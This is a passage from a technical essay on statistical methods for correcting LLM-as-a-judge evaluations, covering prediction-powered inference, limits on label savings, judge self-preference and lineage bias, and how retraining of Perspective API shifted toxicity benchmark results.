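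The example judge isn't accurate enough either. Human labels on 200 randomly chosen test answers would estimate the pass rate with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either side, compared with 10 for the corrected judge.

### Prediction-powered inference

Adding 1,000 judge verdicts to 200 human labels with the Rogan-Gladen estimator can give a worse estimate than the labels alone, because the estimator uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. If the labelled answers are a random sample of the test answers, the share that people called good is itself an estimate of the true pass rate, and the estimator ignores it.

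Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does use that information. It averages the judge's scores over the unlabelled answers, then adds the judge's mean error on the labelled ones:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat y_i}_{\text{judge, unlabelled answers}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j-\hat y_j)}_{\text{people minus judge, labelled answers}}$$

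Let $y$ be the human verdict and $\hat y$ the judge's, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen answers and call 100 good, while the judge passes 120 of the same 200. The mean error, $y - \hat y$, is −10 points. If the judge passes 60% of the other 1,000 answers, the corrected estimate is 60 − 10, or 50%. The method doesn't need separate figures for sensitivity and specificity, and it doesn't divide by J.

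The variance of the plain PPI estimate is the variance of the judge's scores divided by the number of unlabelled answers, plus the variance of the judge's errors divided by the number of labels. In the example, this gives a margin of error of about ±6.8 percentage points. That is only slightly better than using the labels alone, because plain PPI counts a pass as a 100% chance that the answer is good and a fail as 0%. With this judge, the chance is 75% after a pass and 12.5% after a fail, a difference of only 62.5 points.

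A later version, PPI++, gives the judge's scores an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{lab}})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of the labelled answers that people called good, and $\hat p_{\text{lab}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{rest}}$ are the judge's pass rates on the labelled answers and on the others. With a weight of 0 the estimate is the human average, and with a weight of 1 it is plain PPI. The second term adjusts for chance differences between the labelled answers and the rest. If the judge passes fewer of the labelled answers than of the others, the labelled ones were probably worse than average, so the estimate moves up. The best weight in the example is 0.52.

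| Method (200 labels, 1,000 other answers, true rate 50%) | Expected estimate | 95% interval, points either side |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 60% | 3.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 50% | 10.3 |
| Labels alone | 50% | 6.9 |
| Plain PPI | 50% | 6.8 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 50% | 5.7 |

Without a judge, an interval as narrow as the last one would require 291 labels, so using the judge saves labelling about 91 answers.

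### Which correction to use

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that plain PPI has smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples for every imperfect judge that does better than chance, if the labelled answers are a random sample. They also proved that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest variance any standard estimator can reach.

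In practice, Rogan-Gladen intervals can be much wider than those from prediction-powered inference (PPI). One study used Chatbot Arena votes on three pairs of recent models, each including Claude Opus 4, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as labels. The judges' Youden's J was only 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% Rogan-Gladen intervals averaged 76 to 96 points wide on a 100-point scale, compared with 35 to 44 for plain PPI and 27 to 30 for PPI++.

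Even those last figures don't strongly support using the judges. Each pair had 414 to 494 votes, so the labelled samples held roughly 41 to 49. By the usual formula, the labelled votes alone would give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide.

Lee and colleagues accept that their estimator can have a higher variance, but prefer it because PPI can be biased when the calibration set differs from the test set. Suppose the calibration set was built to study the judge's mistakes, so only 25% of its answers are good. The judge passes 45% of the calibration answers (0.9 × 25% plus 0.3 × 75%), and its mean error is −20 points. On a test set where half the answers are good, PPI then gives 60 − 20, or 40%, and adding more labels of the same kind would not fix the bias. With 75% good answers in the calibration set, the mean error is zero and PPI gives 60%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is 50% in both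 cases, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

This advantage requires the judge's errors to depend only on the true label. A bad answer must be equally likely to pass in either set, whatever its length, style or subject. If a judge is more lenient towards long answers, and the test answers are longer than the calibration answers, the specificity estimated from the calibration answers will be wrong for the test answers. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long answers and then combining the results, but this leaves fewer labels for each rate. Their method also assumes the human labels are correct.

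PPI doesn't need this assumption. If people label a random sample of the answers whose pass rate is being estimated, the judge's mean error on the sample is an unbiased estimate of its mean error on the rest, whatever caused the errors. Chen, Lu and colleagues leave the case of differing sets to future work, so the two papers mostly recommend different methods for different situations. I think PPI++ is better on both counts when someone can label a fresh random sample, and the Rogan-Gladen estimator is for older or deliberately unbalanced calibration sets. Anyone who uses it there should have some evidence that the judge's error rates carry over.

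A third approach gives up strict unbiasedness. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the true rate and the judge's error rates together by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed verdicts most probable. They also use the labelled items to set a plausible range for each error rate. The range prevents a few odd labels from producing an absurd error rate, but it introduces some bias if the true error rate lies outside it. The method improved mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) by at most about 9% over comparable methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence. The largest improvements came when labels were scarce.

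### Why a weaker judge can at best halve the labels

All of these methods need human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many labels a correction can save when the judge is no more accurate than the system it scores, which is the case that matters most to developers of new systems. Under their conditions, using the judge helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels, however many answers it scores.

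The conditions are that verdicts are pass or fail, that people label a random sample of the answers, that the estimate is unbiased, and that the judge agrees with the true labels at least 50% of the time but no more often than the system's true pass rate. The last condition is meant to express that the judge is no more accurate than the system. It makes most sense for tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

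The argument has two steps. Dorner and colleagues first show that no unbiased method has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight. With unlimited judge scores, that method multiplies the effective number of labels by

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels across answers. To more than double the labels, the squared correlation would have to exceed one half.

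A judge that agrees with human labels 80% of the time makes 200 errors on 1,000 answers. If 800 of those answers are good, the judge makes as many errors as there are bad answers. If it catches 150 of the bad answers, it has wrongly passed 50, so the other 150 errors must be good answers that it failed. If it catches all 200, it must have failed 200 good ones. Either way, half of the answers it fails are good, and with lower agreement, more than half are.

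A few lines of algebra turn this into the limit. Let $B$ be the share of bad answers, $F$ the share that the judge fails, and $d$ the share that are both bad and failed. The covariance of the two verdicts is $d - BF$. Because $d$ can't exceed $B$, the covariance is at most $B(1-F)$. Because at most half of the failed answers are bad, $d$ can't exceed $F/2$ either, so the covariance is also at most $F(\tfrac12 - B)$. Multiplying the two bounds and dividing by the variances of the two verdicts gives

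$$\rho^2 \le \frac{B(1-F)\cdot F(\tfrac12-B)}{B(1-B)\cdot F(1-F)} = \frac{\tfrac12-B}{1-B} \le \frac12$$

(This covers positive correlations. The requirement of at least 50% agreement deals with negative ones, where a judge would be informative by being reliably wrong.)

The middle expression implies a slightly stricter limit: the judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most twice the system's true pass rate. For a system with 80% good answers, the factor is at most 1.6, and it approaches 2 only as the system approaches perfection. The limit holds even when agreement is high, as with a judge that has 99% agreement on a system that is right 99% of the time.

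The result is even less favourable for the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Rearranging its variance shows that, with a random sample of labelled items and unlimited judge scores, it beats the labels alone only if the squared correlation is above one half. The squared correlation never exceeds one half for a judge that meets Dorner and colleagues' conditions, so the Rogan-Gladen correction can't improve on the pass rate estimated from the human labels alone.

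Real judges mostly saved less than the limit of a factor of two, even when judging systems weaker than themselves. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when the leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the saving then slightly exceeded a factor of two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below that for a stronger one. These models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are involved.

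If checking an answer is much easier than producing it, a judge can make far fewer errors than the system does, and the limit rises in proportion. HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria may be a case where checking is easier. A judge with half as many errors as the system has bad answers could in principle be as useful as having four times as many labels. Dividing the answers into groups before sampling can also help somewhat, though in Dorner and colleagues' experiments, using a judge with grouping rarely gained more than a factor of two over the same grouping without a judge.

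The proof also applies to crowdworkers used as a cheaper substitute for experts. If their majority verdict is less accurate than the system, the same ceiling applies to their labels.

### When there are only a few labels

Most of the formulas above rely on large samples, but many teams have only a few dozen labels. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to work out which methods are safe with so few labels, and built the recommendations into a free software package, evalstats. The package uses a version of PPI++ modified to keep the weight stable when there are few labels.

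The paper recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or version being compared, and evalstats doesn't report corrected statistics with fewer than 15. People should label a random sample, and in a paired comparison they should label the same items for every system. The rule against reusing labels that guided the judge's prompt also applies here, even if someone only tweaked the prompt informally after looking at the labelled items.

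To decide whether a judge is worth using, Arawjo looks at the squared correlation between its scores and the human labels. The effective number of labels is approximately

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{N_{\mathrm{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\dfrac{N_{\mathrm{lab}}}{N}\right)}$$

where $N_{\mathrm{lab}}$ is the number of labelled items and $N$ the total. With 30 labels, 1,000 items and a squared correlation of 0.4, this gives 49. At 0.2 it gives 37, and the simulations found that the real gain could almost disappear. Arawjo therefore suggests aiming for at least 0.4 and dropping the judge below 0.2. The example judge, at 0.375, would just miss the target.

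Thirty labels are enough for the method to work but too few for a precise estimate. Even 49 effective labels give an interval of about 14 percentage points either side of a 50% pass rate.

A judge's pass rate still needs correcting when agreement is good. In simulated comparisons between systems of equal quality, uncorrected judge scores on a five-point scale produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect. This is probably because even a small consistent bias becomes statistically significant when a judge has little random error. Pass-or-fail verdicts produced fewer false findings, but in one simulated case with a kappa of 0.81, about 37% of comparisons between equal systems came out as significant, when the rate should have been 5%.

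One of Arawjo's demonstrations uses invented data to show the effect of such a bias. A judge that gives longer text higher scores rates an app's written feedback before and after a change that makes the feedback shorter and, by construction, 1.5 points better out of 25. The judge's scores agree closely with human scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect), but without correction they show the new version as 0.08 points worse. Correcting them with 15 human-labelled items per version gives an estimated gain of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

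If a judge matches people on all 30 items in a small labelled sample, PPI treats it as free of error, but a judge that is wrong 5% of the time would match on all 30 in about one sample out of five. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items for each system, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails, and disclosing them in the results.

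## Using one calibration for two systems: the MMLU-Pro comparison

Human labels are expensive, so a team that has labelled one system's answers will want to reuse the judge's measured error rates for the next system. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows this only if the judge is equally likely to pass a bad answer from either system, and equally likely to fail a good one. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) analyzed what happens when these rates differ, and found a case where the shared correction gave high confidence that the worse system was better.

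### How a shared correction can reverse a comparison

A judge's Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) can differ between the systems it scores. Let $J_A$ and $J_B$ be its values on the answers of systems A and B, and $\Delta J$ the difference between them. Fiedler proposes checking both J and $\Delta J$ before trusting a corrected comparison. A low J makes the correction unstable, and a $\Delta J$ far from zero means that one system's error rates don't hold for the other.

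The effect is easiest to see when the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, so that both are $(1+J)/2$. System B's expected pass rate is then

$$p_B = \tfrac12 + J_B\,(\theta_B - \tfrac12)$$

where $\theta_B$ is its true rate. The judge's errors pull the pass rate towards 50%, and the correction pushes it back out by dividing the distance from 50% by J. If the correction uses A's value instead of B's, the result is

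$$\hat\theta_B = \tfrac12 + \frac{J_B}{J_A}\,(\theta_B - \tfrac12)$$

Suppose the true rates are 40% for A and 42% for B, and J is 0.3 on A's answers and 0.6 on B's. If A's calibration is used for both, A's estimate is correct at 40%, but B's is 0.5 + 2 × (0.42 − 0.5), or 34%. B is 2 points better than A but appears 6 points worse. Labelling more of A's answers would narrow the interval around B's estimate without correcting the error.

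The uncorrected pass rates in this example are 47% for A and 45.2% for B, so they were already in the wrong order. A shared correction subtracts the same amount from both rates and divides both by the same J, so it can't change their order if J is positive. It only widens the gap, here from 1.8 points to 6.

When sensitivity and specificity differ from each other, the bias in B's estimate is

$$\frac{\theta_B\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta_B)\,\Delta q_0}{J_A}$$

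where $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on B minus those on A. This formula exposes a weakness in $\Delta J$ as a warning sign. Suppose a judge is simply more lenient towards B, with a sensitivity of 0.90 instead of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.75 instead of 0.80. J is 0.65 on both systems and $\Delta J$ is zero, yet B's estimate is 7.7 points too high whatever its true rate. It is safer to compare the two error rates separately. Fiedler's reporting checklist does ask for both of them, alongside J.

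Using prediction-powered inference doesn't remove the problem if the labels still come from another system. The best weight in PPI++ normally falls towards zero as J does, so a poor judge's scores barely shift the estimate away from the human average. Fiedler shows that when the labels come from A and the estimate is for B, only a weight of 1/J can remove the bias, and that this weight turns the formula into the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

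### Simulated comparisons

Fiedler simulated comparisons between two systems whose true rates differed by 5 points. With a J of 0.3 on both, the uncorrected gap would be only 1.5 points. As Fiedler raised J on the better system, the bias of the shared correction grew steadily. Once the two J values differed by 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than no correction, and its intervals contained the true gap less often.

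The shared correction's intervals also missed the true gap too often when the mismatch was small. In a second set of simulations, Fiedler held the difference in J at 0.05 and varied the judge's overall quality, and the problem appeared even at moderate values of J. The formula for equal error rates may explain this. If J is 0.30 on A and 0.35 on B, and B's true rate is 75%, the shared correction estimates B's rate at 79%, an error nearly as large as the gap under study.

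Separate labels for each system removed most of the Rogan-Gladen estimator's bias but left it with a large variance. PPI++ with separate labels kept coverage close to 95% throughout. The conditions were favourable for the separate corrections because the simulated data satisfied their assumptions.

### Mathematics and biology

For a test on real answers, Fiedler used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key supplies the true labels. The two systems were Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, small models far weaker than current leading systems. Fiedler chose them because they perform similarly on the subjects studied. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, each saw a question and a model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

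The comparison used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared correction used labels on Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an existing system with labels and Gemma 3 a new one without any. Another version of the Rogan-Gladen correction used labels on both models' answers, which required twice as many labels. One version of PPI++ used labels on both models' answers to half of the calibration questions, so it required the same number of labels as the shared correction. A second version did so for all of the calibration questions.

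With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen were as follows, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

| Method | Labels | Mathematics (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | None | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | Qwen only | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate | Both models, double cost | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
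| PPI++, separate | Both models, same cost as shared | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
| PPI++, separate | Both models, double cost | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. The other judge produced the same reversal, at −21.8 points (−34.1 to −11.7).

Mistral Large's J in biology was 0.094 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.382 on Qwen's. The interval for the lower figure ran from −0.056 to 0.247, so its verdicts on Gemma 3 may have carried no information. Most of the difference came from sensitivity, since the judge marked about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers wrong but 1% of Qwen's. With Qwen's error rates, the correction treated nearly every answer marked wrong as actually wrong, so it estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 24% when the true figure was 77%. The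 bias formula predicts an error of 46 points, which is most of the actual 52-point error.

Both judges marked the same share of Gemma 3's correct biology answers as wrong, which suggests that something about those answers was responsible. One possible reason is that the test counts an answer as correct if the letter is right, while the judges graded the reasoning. If the model picked the right letter after incomplete reasoning, a judge that marked the answer wrong would be counted as making an error, even if it had assessed the reasoning correctly.

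PPI++ gave the correct direction for the lead in biology but overestimated its size. Three of its four biology intervals, across both judges, were entirely above the true lead. At a J of 0.094, PPI++'s best weight for the judge is below 0.1, so Gemma 3's estimate came almost entirely from the labelled questions, where Gemma 3 probably did better by chance than on the test questions.

The mathematics results show the limits of $\Delta J$ as a diagnostic. For Mistral Large, it was −0.119, with an interval from −0.253 to 0.016. Because the interval includes zero, the check did not clearly indicate a problem, but the shared correction still produced a confident lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. The difference in sensitivity alone was 6 points, with an interval from 2 to 10, which excludes zero and would have been a warning.

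A comparison can also come out right by accident. On the benchmark's law questions, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, while the true rates were 33% and 31%. Gemma 3's uncorrected lead of 2.5 points was almost exactly right because both pass rates were 39 points too high, so the errors cancelled. They might not cancel for another pair of models.

### Judges that favour their own answers

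A judge's error rates depend on which system wrote the answer, partly because of self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own answers higher than they deserve. In this setting, self-preference mainly lowers specificity, meaning that the judge more often marks a wrong answer correct when it wrote that answer.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured self-preference in 12 models. In one experiment, the models wrote programs for 177 coding problems and then judged whether each program would pass each of 5,685 tests. Running the programs gave the true results. For each judge, the researchers calculated the share of failed tests that it wrongly marked as passed, then divided the share for its own programs by the share for programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

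GPT-5's ratio was 20 (interval 17 to 25). OpenAI's open-weight 120-billion-parameter model had a ratio of 6, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8. Four of the 12 judges had ratios between 0.83 and 1.08, with intervals that included 1. GPT-5's ratio is less bad than it sounds, because its verdicts were right 97% of the time. It probably passed very few of other models' failures, which would make the denominator small and the ratio large.

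A better author's mistakes are also subtler, so any judge would find them harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 wherever there was enough data, but the open-weight model's fell to about 1 among the hardest programs. On HealthBench, where the reference was a majority vote of five other judges, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of 4 to 5 points out of 100. This is a reason to run the same test on GPT-5.4, the official grader for HealthBench Professional, where OpenAI's own models compete.

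Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of the earlier evidence for self-preference reflects judges' confusion instead. A model that got a question wrong is likely to judge answers to that question badly, whoever wrote them. So they compared each judge's support for its own wrong answer with its support for another model's wrong answer to the same question. Over 37,448 comparisons, subtracting this control left only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference. Some judges still showed a sizeable self-preference. On general-knowledge questions it had got wrong, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own answer an average 65% chance of being the better one, compared with about 42% for other models' wrong answers.

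These results are compatible. Pombal and colleagues also divide by a judge's errors on other authors' answers, so their ratio already removes general leniency, though it doesn't match answers question by question. Self-preference seems to be real for some judges on some tasks and absent for many others, so developers have to measure it for the judge they use.

Hiding the author's name may not be enough to stop judges from favouring their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that judges raised the scores of items labelled as their own and lowered the scores of items labelled as another's, regardless of who had produced them. They also found that self-preference disappeared without the labels. But the prompts that Pombal and colleagues published don't include the author's name, and several of their judges still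 favoured their own work.

### Shared training data and lineage

A judge can also give inflated scores to a "student", a model trained on text from the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave this effect its name. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three source models then judged the students against one another.

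The leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average win rate that the two source models in a pair give that student. If that average is 50%, a score of 24% means that the student wins 62% of comparisons when its own source is the judge and 38% when the other source is. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 24% with one student model and 28% with the other. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was about zero.

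The effect was weaker when the judge was less closely related to the source model. The score was 8.9% for relatives from the same series and 2.8% for relatives from a different series. The judges could rarely identify their students' answers, although a small classifier could identify the source of an answer 82% of the time. All of these models are now old. The main experiment also had no human labels, so it shows that judges' disagreements depend on which models they are related to, but not which judge is wrong.

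A newer and much smaller test found no leakage. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on dental-hygiene coaching written by Claude Sonnet 5. None of the five judges met the study's criterion for favouring its own model family or the source of the training data. With 200 test scenarios and no expert labels, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

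Judges may favour models from their own family even when neither model trained on the other's output. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models judge one another's answers in pairs, without letting any model score its own. A family's answers got 6.7 points more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges, and this gap ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Controlling for quality with human verdicts barely changed the effect.

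Their study also shows that this bias is easy to mismeasure. When they compared a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. Comparing different judges on the same family's answers removed this distortion and showed that Yi's judge was as biased as Qwen's.

Bias toward models from the same family can't explain Fiedler's biology result, however, because Gemma 4 31B marked 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers wrong and under 3% of Qwen's. Choosing a judge unrelated to either system removes one source of unequal errors but leaves others, such as differences in style or in how fully a model explains its answers.

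### The cost of labelling every system

Fiedler's remedy is to label answers from every system in the comparison until the judge's error rates prove stable across them. If each system gets as many labels as the first had, two systems require twice as many labels and ten systems require ten times as many.

Labelling both models' answers doesn't have to take more labels, though. In mathematics, the shared correction used 430 labels, all on Qwen's answers, and estimated a lead of −8.9 points. PPI++ used the same number of labels, divided equally between the two models, and estimated a lead of −0.9 points, with an interval that included the true value. For a single comparison with a fixed labelling budget, it is therefore better to divide the labels between the systems.

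Sharing a calibration can save labels only over many later comparisons, because first showing that the error rates are stable takes many labels. With a judge whose sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7, and 100 good and 100 bad answers from each system, the difference in specificity between the systems is uncertain by about ±13 points and the difference in sensitivity by about ±8. If the judge were 5 points more lenient on both good and bad answers from one system, the difference could easily go undetected, and it would bias the shared correction by about 8 points.

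Estimating the difference in specificity to within 2 points would take about 4,000 bad answers from each system. Human labels on 4,000 randomly chosen answers from each would measure the gap between the systems to within about 2 points without a judge. Stability between two systems is also weak evidence of stability on a third, so a new model with a different style or different training data needs its own labels.

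## A reference retrained without notice: Perspective API

In the comparisons so far, researchers checked evaluators against fixed labels and answer keys. Many studies used Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity, as a reference while Jigsaw kept retraining the model behind it.

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, building on work with Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. A website sends the service a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for attributes such as insults and threats. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021, according to Jigsaw (2021).

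Researchers adopted Perspective because it was free, fast and easy to use. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it. In 83 of them, Perspective was one of the systems being tested. Another 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure behaviour online and 29 to filter training data, and the remaining 18 were critiques. Two benchmarks did much to make it a standard. RealToxicityPrompts, from 2020, gives a language model the beginning of a sentence and uses Perspective to score the continuation. HELM, a large benchmark suite that Stanford researchers released in November 2022, included the same test.

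Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, with no direct help for users moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues still gave that date in late August 2026. The notice says the service is closing because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

### What a score of 0.7 means

Perspective learned from human ratings. VentureBeat reports that for one large set of comments, Jigsaw showed each comment to 3 to 10 raters, and occasionally many more, so that a model could learn the probability that a person would find a comment toxic. The service's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, describes the score the same way. On this reading, a score of 0.7 means that about seven in ten readers would call the comment toxic.

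That reading has two problems. The raters' instructions didn't match the public definition, which requires a comment to be both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people away. According to Hartmann and colleagues, raters could label a comment toxic if either condition held. Jigsaw also normalised the scores on a set of comments that was half toxic and half non-toxic, and few real forums have that proportion.

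The even split matters a lot. Suppose a score $s$ really is the probability that a comment is toxic when half of all comments are. In a forum where the toxic share is $\pi$, the probability $P$ for a comment with that score follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

With a score of 0.7, the first factor on the right is 2.33. If 5% of the forum's comments are toxic, the second factor is 1/19, and the probability that the comment is toxic is about 11%. If 20% are toxic, the probability is 37%. The same score therefore corresponds to different probabilities in different forums. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the toxic and non-toxic comments in each forum resemble those in Jigsaw's set.

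The score also doesn't measure how severe a comment is. Perhaps nine readers in ten would call a crude insult toxic, but only five in ten would say the same about a politely worded suggestion that an ethnic group should leave the country. A model that predicted readers' reactions perfectly would score the insult higher, even though many people would consider the suggestion worse.

To report how much of a set of texts is toxic, researchers must choose a threshold. RealToxicityPrompts counts text as toxic above 0.5, and many social scientists have used 0.7. A comment platform described in the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* used 0.8 by default, but only to warn the commenter and, if the comment still scored above the threshold, send it to a human moderator. A poor threshold there wastes some of the moderators' time, but in a study nobody reviews the flagged items, and the share above the threshold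 is reported as the result.

If 50 of 1,000 comments are toxic, the true rate is 5%. At a low threshold, the classifier might flag 40 of the toxic comments and 95 of the others, for a reported rate of 13.5%. At a higher threshold, it might flag 25 toxic comments and 19 others, for 4.4%. The Rogan-Gladen correction can recover the true rate from either figure, but only if someone has measured the classifier's error rates at that threshold, on that kind of text, and with that version. Hartmann and colleagues found that the threshold was often unreported. Perspective's users also had no way to pin a version.

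Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. Its accuracy could fall sharply when it was used outside its original purpose. In one study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, even the best possible threshold gave an F1 of only 0.33 against human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress.

### Scoring the same sentences again

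Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how much the scores had changed. In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective and compared the results with the published scores, which dated from before September 2020. The text was identical, so any difference beyond noise had to come from the service.

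About 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did, while 232 that had not counted as toxic now did. The researchers report a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts, but the counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46%. The prompts' average toxicity score fell from 0.29 to 0.19. The distributions of all the other attributes also shifted, most of all for threats.

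Part of this fall probably comes from the use of Perspective itself to build the dataset, with 25,000 sentences picked from each quarter of the score range. Highly toxic sentences are rare in ordinary web text, so a search for 25,000 of them will also collect many harmless sentences that the 2020 classifier misjudged. A new version with different errors would score many of those lower, even if it were no more lenient in general. On rescoring, the top quarter shrank from 25,000 sentences to 5,228. The 49% is therefore a poor guide to how much scores changed on ordinary text, though it does describe the change in a benchmark that many researchers were using.

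The individual changes look mostly like corrections. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one asking whether the reader was developing an internet-connected product fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The score for a sentence with a misspelled obscenity rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Jigsaw presented a new multilingual model in 2022 that reads text character by character, which may explain why scores for foreign names and disguised swear words changed so much. But Pozzobon and colleagues list only the most extreme changes, and they had no human labels to show whether the newer scores were more accurate overall.

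Retraining a classifier makes old results incomparable with new ones, even if the classifier improves. In the example of 1,000 comments, suppose retraining cuts the false alarms at the low threshold from 95 to 38 and changes nothing else. The reported toxicity rate falls from 13.5% to 7.8%, although the comments are the same. Correcting the new figure with the old error rates gives −3%, which is impossible.

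### Thirty-seven models in a new order

HELM's maintainers scored each model when they added it and did not update the score afterward, so by April 2023 the ranking included scores from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored output of all 37 models at once.

On HELM's main measure, the share of continuations that count as toxic, 13 models changed score and 24 changed rank, since others can pass a model whose own score stays the same. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the furthest, from 35th place to 23rd (first place is the least toxic), as its toxic share on toxic prompts fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. A model from Anthropic dropped five places when its share rose from 9.3% to 9.5%.

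These moves were large because the models had similar scores. A change of 1.7 points was enough to move a model past a dozen others. With about 1,000 prompts, the sampling error on a share near 10% could be around a point, so many of the ranks would have been uncertain even with a stable classifier. The least toxic models stayed near the top, and models that HELM had added recently kept their scores. The researchers were surprised that the problem had appeared so soon, when HELM was only about six months old.

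### How inherited scores flatter a new method

A researcher who develops a way to make language models less toxic has to compare it with earlier methods. Rerunning those methods is a lot of work, so the researcher may copy their scores from earlier papers. If Perspective has changed since those scores were measured, the copied scores and the new ones come from different instruments.

Let $b_1$ be the baseline's toxicity according to the old version of the classifier, $b_2$ its toxicity according to the new version, and $m_2$ the new method's toxicity according to the new version. The apparent improvement is

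$$b_1 - m_2 = (b_2 - m_2) + (b_1 - b_2)$$

The first bracket is the improvement measured with a single version of the classifier. The second is the change in the baseline's score caused by retraining the classifier. Suppose an old paper reports 40% for a baseline that would score 30% today. If a new method scores 31% today, the new paper reports a 9-point improvement, but retraining accounts for 10 points and the new method is 1 point worse than the baseline.

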